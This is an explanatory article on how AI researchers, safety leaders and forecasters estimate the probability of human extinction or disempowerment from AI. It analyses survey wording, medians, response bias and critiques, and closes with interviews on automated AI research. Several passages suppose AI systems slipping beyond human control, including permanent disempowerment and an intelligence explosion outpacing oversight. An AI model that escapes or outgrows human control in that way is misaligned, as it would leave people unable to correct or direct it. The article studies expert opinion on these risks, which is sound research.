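# How likely experts think human extinction from AI is, and how the existential-risk community ranks AI safety

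## What the surveys ask and how to read their numbers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. No such disaster has ever happened, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past cases. Since 2008 they have instead asked AI scientists, safety specialists, experienced forecasters and others to estimate it, and the published answers range from nearly zero to nearly one.

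Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a median of 5% among researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. A February 2026 survey of leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work produced a median of 25%. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. Grace and colleagues asked, in October 2023, about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The safety leaders gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war. Adding a deadline can only lower a consistent person's probability, and admitting more causes can only raise it, so we cannot tell from the wording alone which figure should be higher. The respondents also differed, since most AI researchers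 work on something other than safety, while the leaders had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

Who answers can matter a great deal, even when the wording hardly changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question from Grace and colleagues for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap between the two surveys' results, though, because the adapted question also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

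### Four outcomes

In conversation, people in the field ask each other for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Survey designers usually define the outcome they are asking about, but they do not all choose the same one.

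Human extinction means the death of every human being, but the term needs a working definition when money or reputation depends on the answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a tournament in which subject specialists debated long-run threats with "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-run questions. *The extinction tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that the organisers counted it as extinction if the world population fell below 5,000. They also asked about "catastrophe", the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. There may be no such event in recorded history, since the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

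Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, whether or not anyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the broader idea of existential catastrophe. His *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term "existential risk" to any threat that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction, in part because humanity will inevitably go extinct sooner or later. An end that comes after an immensely long and full history is hardly the disaster people have in mind. The definition would also leave out a collapse from which the survivors never recover. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, counts such a collapse as an existential risk, along with some lasting dystopias.

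The four outcomes come apart in simple cases:

| What happens | Extinction | Catastrophe (over 10% dead in five years) | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone uses AI to design a virus; two billion people die in a year and the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No | No |
| People live on in comfort, but machines make every important decision for ever | No | No | Probably | Disputed |

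A future in which people are comfortable but powerless is hard to classify. It falls outside both of the tournament's categories because nobody has died. Someone answering the survey by Grace and colleagues would have to decide whether such a life is "similarly" severe to extinction, and reasonable people could disagree. Bostrom's paper gives some grounds for counting it. He treats a harm as terminal if it irreversibly cripples people's chances of living the life they aspire to, and his examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. A powerless future could meet that definition even if people were comfortable. He also describes "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity can never develop into anything greater.

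The opposing view is that control matters mainly for what people do with it. If machines reliably brought about what people would want after careful thought, much of humanity's potential might survive the loss of control. One safety leader in the 2026 survey held roughly this view, and would not call humanity disempowered as long as people's considered preferences kept a major influence over the future. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report very different probabilities of "extinction or disempowerment" if only one of them counts losing control to machines that still do what people would want.

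### Deadlines and conditions

A probability of extinction means little without a date. In the forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The last figure is 150 times the first because it covers a longer period.

People often leave out the deadline when they repeat someone else's estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites individual estimates of over 10% within a decade, about 50% with no time limit, and reportedly 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and developers do not slow down. Readers can't rank these by pessimism as they stand, because their time limits and conditions differ. CBS News (2026) left the ten-year limit out of its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, so a reader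 who saw only the headline could easily mistake the figure for a lifetime total.

Converting a risk estimate from one deadline to another requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk were 10% in every decade, humanity's chance of surviving the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 would be 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, so the risk by 2100 would be about 54%. But someone who expects a single dangerous period, around the time machines first overtake people, might estimate 10% for the coming decade and only 12% by 2100.

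The evidence from AI researchers fits that second pattern. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some respondents a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years. Their median answer was 5%, the same as in the group given no deadline, and their mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% in that group. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lay within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date.

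The conditions in survey questions cause as much confusion as the deadlines. For one question about long-run effects, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. They define this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, which reflect how dangerous respondents think the technology would be but not how likely they think it is to arrive.

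To get from a conditional to an unconditional figure, one has to add up both branches. Take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the work people can do, and a deadline of 2100:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

Two forecasters can agree on how dangerous AGI would be but give different unconditional probabilities of extinction from AI, because they disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100. She puts the risk of AI causing extinction by that date at 10% if AGI arrives and 0.5% if it does not, since weaker systems might still help someone build a weapon. Her overall probability is 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 0.5% = 7.15%. A colleague who accepts both risk figures but gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 gets 2.4%, about a third of her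 figure.

The sum works for one person's beliefs at a time. Multiplying one group's median estimate for AGI by another group's median estimate for the danger it poses can produce an estimate that nobody in either group holds. The same sum applies to estimates that depend on policy. If someone puts the risk at 70% "given no regulation", their overall estimate also depends on how likely they think regulation is and how much risk they think would remain with it.

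### What the percentages measure

All of these figures are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. A person who says 10% means that, given what they know, extinction seems about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of ten. Bostrom defines the probability of a risk this way, as the best current subjective estimate. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom argues that the risk was real in the sense that matters for decisions, because the people deciding did not yet know that.

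A subjective probability can rest on a detailed argument or on very little. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has given estimates himself, and Scribner quotes him saying that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

For ordinary forecasts, a track record helps separate good judgement from bad. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them. Researchers can also calculate a Brier score for each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and the method becomes informative over many questions.

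Forecasters can be scored on human extinction only once, and no one would be left to score them if it happened. Survival would also reveal little about who forecast better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 1%, and humanity is still here in 2101. The second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.0001 against 0.01, where lower is better). But both expected survival, so an observer who had found them equally credible should now favour the second by only about 52 to 48.

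Researchers can check the same people's forecasts about nearer events. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI researchers had expected this to take much longer. That is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of timing, but it doesn't show whether 5% was too high or too low for extinction. The risk of extinction also depends on how people and machines behave once the technology exists. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI and may have no special skill at forecasting.

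### Median and mean

Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 21.2%. One person accounts for most of the difference. If the person who answered 90% had said 20%, the mean would drop to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%.

Real answers show much the same pattern. Grace and colleagues received answers from 1,321 researchers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could cite the same data to write that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, but neither number is a consensus.

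The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean is the probability a reader should adopt after deciding to trust every respondent equally, and it keeps the alarmed minority in view. However, it barely reflects differences among very low estimates. If the person who said 1% had said 0.001%, the mean would fall only from 21.2% to 21.0%. That matters in any comparison with rare natural disasters, where the whole argument may depend on whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

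### The existential-risk community

Many of the people who ask these questions, and some who answer them, belong to the existential-risk community, made up of researchers, funders and organisations whose stated aim is to make existential catastrophe less likely. Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk and gave the community an agenda. Its rough ranking of ways intelligent life might suddenly die out put "badly programmed superintelligence" only fourth, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Effective altruism, a movement that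 tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, took shape during the same years, with Oxford as one of its centres. It brought the field many recruits and most of its large donors. One of those donors, Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the survey behind the 5% median.

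## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

The 5% median comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. She ran the first in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the most recent published answers date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch.

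### Invitations and questions

In every wave, the team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not their work concerned safety. For the first wave, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 responded (21%). *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that 738 of about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences responded (17%). In 2023 the team added four more venues and wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

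The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts had first run two pilots of about 1,000 invitations each, one with payment and one without, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Everyone also got an advance notice and at least four reminders. A curious recipient could still have guessed at the content, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys.

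To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 everyone had to say how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run, assuming that it will exist at some point. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey they received one of three direct questions about extinction:

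- About half got the general question about "future AI advances".
- About a quarter got a version in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The rest got the general question with "within the next 100 years" added.

The random assignment lets the team compare wordings, since the groups should differ only by chance.

### The extinction answers

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
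|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
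| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the general question, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians hardly changed between waves. In 2022, only about 150 people answered each of the two direct questions, a small sample for a figure that newspapers quoted widely, but samples several times larger gave the same medians in 2023. Researchers from the four added venues held similar views to those from the original two.

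Respondents asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction caused by AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more probable. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this was due either to chance differences between small groups or to the known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 data, where the gap between the two means was 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error. Wording alone can apparently move the median from 5% to 10%, so "5%" is more precise than these answers can support.

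The question with five outcomes produced a lower mean than the direct questions in 2023, 9% against 16.2%, although the medians were equal. One likely reason is that people dividing 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the other four. The mean on this question was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Part of the drop after 2022 may reflect a difference in who answered the question rather than growing optimism, because 27% of the 2022 respondents did not finish the survey, compared with 5% in 2023.

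None of these questions isolates literal extinction, and Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations. She and her colleagues wanted to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive, so they cannot tell how much of the 5% is for everyone dying. Reporting the result as a "5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster when given the chance, and in Grace's experience AI researchers more often worry about things other than extinction.

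### Hope and fear in the same answers

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Nearly two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes.

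Respondents' estimates varied widely. One in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, while in 2022 a quarter put it at zero. The median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023.

The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and about half of that 70% chose "much more". The question's definition of safety research covered any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, including making systems easier for people to interpret, so a researcher who cared only about present-day failures could also have wanted it prioritized more.

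Support was weaker when the team asked about a specific argument for long-run danger, summarising a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

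Despite their extinction estimates, most respondents did not favor slower progress. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 38% chose faster. About 55% also attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can, without contradiction, see a 5% chance of disaster, expect large benefits from faster progress, and think that most public fear is about the wrong things.

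### The 85% who did not answer

Critics of the survey have often pointed to its 15% response rate. Grace replies that this is normal or better for a survey of this kind. She cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A later survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample if people's views on AI risk affected their decision to take part.

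A little algebra shows how large the effect would have to be. Let *p* be the true share of researchers who would say 5% or more, and suppose these people are *k* times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. Their share among respondents is then

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If half the respondents say 5% or more (*s* = 1/2) and such people were twice as likely to answer (*k* = 2), then only a third of the field would say 5% or more (*p* = 1/3), and the true median would be below 5%. With an overall response rate of 15%, 22.5% of the more worried researchers and 11.25% of the rest would have replied.

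In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or higher on the question about high-level machine intelligence, which every respondent had to answer before continuing. The true share would be one half if researchers who held that view were about 1.37 times (57.8 / 42.2) as likely to respond as the others, which corresponds to response rates of roughly 17% and 13%. The published median is therefore quite sensitive to a modest difference in willingness to answer.

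The best evidence against a large difference comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Among those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace argues that such people are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of its topic. They would also be less likely to recognise the organisers.

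Her argument works well against the suspicion that committed safety advocates produced the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal". Even if all of them gave 5% or more, about 53% of the other respondents would have done so too. Her argument is weaker against a milder bias. People who have thought little about AI risk can still differ in how uneasy they feel about AI, and the uneasy ones may be a little more willing to answer questions about its future.

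Grace and colleagues could compare respondents and non-respondents directly only on facts they could look up, which they collected for random samples of 369 people who answered the 2023 survey and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Given these large differences, a response-rate ratio of 1.37 between more and less worried researchers would not be extraordinary. However, the traits they measured had little connection with the extinction answers. Industry and academic researchers both had a median of 5%. People in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%, so their underrepresentation would make the published figure too low.

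The effect of seniority is less certain. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would ignore the survey and leave it to juniors, and she told *Scientific American* for "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that she had ignored it herself. The citation figures support her suspicion about who responded, but they don't suggest that it mattered much. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, slightly above the overall share. Among people with at least 20 years in their field, though, the share was 48%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is reasonable for differences of this size, but the median among the longest-serving researchers was below 5%.

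People who looked at the questions and left could also have biased the results. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey without answering anything. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share of respondents who gave 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. This assumption is deliberately extreme, and Grace points out that people could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and that extinction did not come up until the third.

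Grace also has a little evidence on why people refuse. In 2024 the team gave invitees a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Only twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from such research, including a worry that "long-term" risks would get attention at the expense of other problems. This suggests to Grace that at most about 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, and she thinks even that unlikely. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, about 53% of the field would still answer 5% or more, assuming everyone else resembled the respondents.

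Critics of the 2022 wave also thought that most people had skipped the extinction questions, since only 149 of 738 respondents had answered the general one. Grace replies that the software had shown it to only a random fraction of them. In 2023, about 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct questions, and people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question. This defence is weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents did not finish, but the 2023 wave had the same medians with hardly any drop-out.

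Overall, the evidence makes a doubling look unlikely, but a gap of about a third remains possible. The typical AI researcher's answer could therefore be 2% or 3% rather than 5%. But even if the people who gave 5% or more were twice as likely to respond, about 41% of the field would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 27% would give it at least 10%. Only a far larger bias would mean that these researchers are a small minority. Grace suggests testing for bias by paying some invitees much more than $50 and seeing whether the reluctant people who then take part give different answers.

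### Framing, funding and choice of experts

Some of the researchers who spoke to Scientific American objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take it. He thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. He argued that, given this assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

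One of the questions does assume that such machines will arrive, so someone who thinks them impossible must still say how dangerous they would be. But the three direct extinction questions do not make this assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so it cannot account for the main finding. Grace adds that half the respondents considered everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Asking about extinction at all may still make it seem more plausible, and the surveys cannot measure that effect because everyone who finished had to consider extinction.

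Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from urgent present-day problems. Grace replied that people want to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The version of the question that specified a mechanism, loss of control, drew higher estimates, so vagueness does not seem to have inflated the results.

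Dietterich also doubted that most people who fill in such surveys perform "a careful risk analysis", and the team did not ask them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this criticism and calls the answers rough guesses. She says they are still useful because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Governments also have to guess, since any decision to speed up or restrain a technology depends on some view of its dangers. These are good reasons to run the survey and to treat its results as evidence that the field has not dismissed the danger, but they do not justify putting a median of 5% into a cost-benefit calculation.

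Some critics suspect that respondents write 5% when they mean something far smaller, because they rarely deal with tiny probabilities. Grace thinks a person who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also notes that many people answered 10% or 50%, which would be hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. Her point is persuasive for those high answers but less so for the many people near the median, who may have just picked a round number that felt small.

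The organisers' ties to effective altruism also drew criticism. Besides the Open Philanthropy grant, AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns about AI risk, told Scientific American that some people in AI resent the movement's influence over the field's agenda. Grace responded that she had written a detailed case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think.

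She has since replied more fully about money, saying that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any one donor. Much of the survey money, roughly $100,000, went to the respondents to reduce the bias that critics suspect. It would be strange to spend so much on reducing bias and then tilt the results.

This addresses deliberate distortion, but people who already think existential risk is important could also influence the results more subtly, by choosing to ask about it and by using their own vocabulary. Openness helps here because others can examine every choice. The team registered the 2023 analysis in advance and released the questions and the anonymised answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Tom Adamczewski had reworked the data and published open-source code that anyone can use to run their own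 analysis.

Mitchell also asked why the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who attend those might well give extinction a lower probability and other harms more weight, but the survey can't show whether they would. Its results describe people who publish at the large technical venues, and the team added only more of these when it expanded the survey from two venues to six.

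### How the dated forecasts turned out

The same respondents also estimated when AI would reach dozens of nearer milestones. In 2017, Grace and colleagues noted that many of these estimates fell within the next decade, which is now over, and would therefore provide evidence of how reliable the forecasters were.

The 2016 respondents underestimated how quickly AI would improve at language tasks. They expected it to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could already do so at the end of 2022. They did not expect AI to write a best-selling book until 2049. The 2023 respondents gave that at least an even chance within ten years, which moved the estimate well over a decade earlier.

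For some jobs, forecasts moved later rather than earlier. The 2016 respondents thought AI could match truck drivers by 2027, shop workers by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. The 2022 and 2023 respondents gave later dates for all three, which suggests that the earlier group had underestimated how hard physical work is to automate.

The respondents' largest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result settled one of the prize problems after three years. The survey's wording required the machine to work without further human input, so whether the result strictly qualifies depends on how much help the system had, but human guidance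 could hardly account for a difference of 24 years. An early sign of faster progress came in July 2024, nine months after the survey closed, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Several forecasts cannot be checked yet. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house by 2040. They put only a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so neither outcome would prove that forecast wrong. Their dates for the distant future depended heavily on how the question was phrased, since they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to do every job until 2116.

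The respondents misjudged which kinds of work would be hard for machines, even though this was their own field of expertise. Shifting every forecast by the same amount would therefore not correct the errors. Estimates of extinction risk depend on similar judgments about what AI will be able to do, and in what order.

The errors in timing could also have affected the extinction answers directly. A respondent who expected high-level machine intelligence around the middle of the century may have assumed that researchers would have decades to make it safe. If that respondent now expects it much sooner, 5% may seem too low. But three years of working with far more capable systems may instead have reassured some respondents. The 2024 answers, once AI Impacts publishes them, will give a first indication of whether the field's estimates have risen or fallen.

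## Other surveys and interviews of AI researchers

The same team wrote the questions and chose the venues for every AI Impacts survey, so its methods may have affected the 5% median. Several other teams have polled or interviewed AI researchers, but most did not ask for a probability of extinction, so their results can't directly confirm or refute the 5% figure. They do show whether concern about catastrophe is common in other samples and how it ranks against researchers' other worries.

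### Whether to slow down

In the newest survey result, which Sandle (2026) reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

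A majority for slowing down would be a change from October 2023, when only 35% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress. Researchers may well have changed their minds since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But comparing the two surveys is a poor way to measure any change. Frontier development is a small part of AI research, and someone who wants the largest companies to slow down may still want faster progress in medical imaging. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a modest delay with people who want a ban. Researchers might favour slowing or stopping because they worry about unemployment or the power of a few companies, without thinking extinction at all likely.

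In a 2024 University College London (UCL) survey with a different question about pace, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. People who were happy with the current speed could also disagree with that statement, so the share who wanted a slowdown was probably below 40%, which is compatible with the 35% from the year before.

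In this sample, respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks.

### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey as probably the largest of AI researchers so far. The team identified 165,226 people who had posted work since 2020 in four AI-related categories of a large online repository of preprints (papers posted without waiting for a journal). They emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses that the team analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

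These respondents are more varied than the AI Impacts sample. Anyone whose paper appeared in the relevant category could receive an invitation, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

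O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They object that the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a forecast hides the uncertainty and disagreement within the field. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* makes the related point that the answers are useful for showing how researchers perceive risk now, not for predicting what will happen. The objection is fair when applied to headlines that quote only a median, but less fair when applied to the survey itself, because Grace and colleagues published the whole range of answers, from 0% to 70%, which shows how widely researchers disagree.

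Of the UCL respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. When the UCL respondents chose from a list of possible harms, 77% picked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. These were also the British public's top three.

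The team also asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted each of the 3,718 answers by hand into up to three of 51 categories. Only 3%, or roughly 110 people, named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give existential risk. The figure is good evidence that few researchers worry most about extinction. The low response rate probably doesn't change that. Even if researchers with this worry were half as likely as others to reply, their true share would be just under 6%, by the formula from the previous section.

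It is much weaker evidence about how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5% and be nearly certain that AI-generated misinformation is already damaging elections. Asked for one worry, this researcher could easily name misinformation, and would then count among the 97%. The open question also produced so many separate categories of concern that none got a large share of the answers. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control (whether AI systems will act in line with human interests and remain under human control). Many people in AI safety would regard that as an earlier stage of the same problem. Combining the two categories would give at most 7%, about the same as jobs.

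The team goes further and concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The researchers' list of worries fits that conclusion, but it's harder to reconcile with the 51% who agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (24% disagreed). The question had no date, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of the distant future. The survey was also done in June and July 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

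O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues, whose results are closer to the AI Impacts findings. It covered 2,352 AI scientists, 8% of those invited. Bao's team grouped people by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Only about 10% of the scientists were sceptical of AI. Grace and colleagues found the same mixture of hope and fear, so at least this part of their results does not depend on asking about extinction.

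Researchers might discount extinction because they believe current methods can't produce the kind of AI that could cause it. In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. Anyone who has since changed their mind about that has one less reason to give a low estimate of extinction risk.

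### Interviews about automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about what would happen if AI systems took over the work of AI research. Twenty of the 25 identified such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

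Most participants expected AI research to be automated gradually. AI systems would first speed up human researchers, mainly by writing code. They would then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and eventually run entire research cycles without help. A system could then design a better successor, which could design a better one still. Such a feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion, and the fear is that capabilities would grow faster than anyone could check or control them. Participants largely agreed that such recursive improvement was possible, but disagreed about when it might come, how fast it would go and what governments should do about it.

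Participants most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress hidden from the public. Of the 20 with a clear view on whether companies would release systems able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and four expected a public release. Twelve interviews included the argument that a release would help competitors, and ten included the argument that computing power is scarce and worth more inside the company. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Ten interviews included the counterargument that companies need revenue and investment, which would push them to sell the systems.

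The figure of 20 out of 25 comes from a sample that was not random. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. It invited 182 people in all, and those who thought the subject silly had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. The interviewers also spent most of the conversation on automated research, which may have made it seem more urgent to participants by the end. Even with a random sample of 25, the range of uncertainty would be wide, from roughly 59% to 93%.

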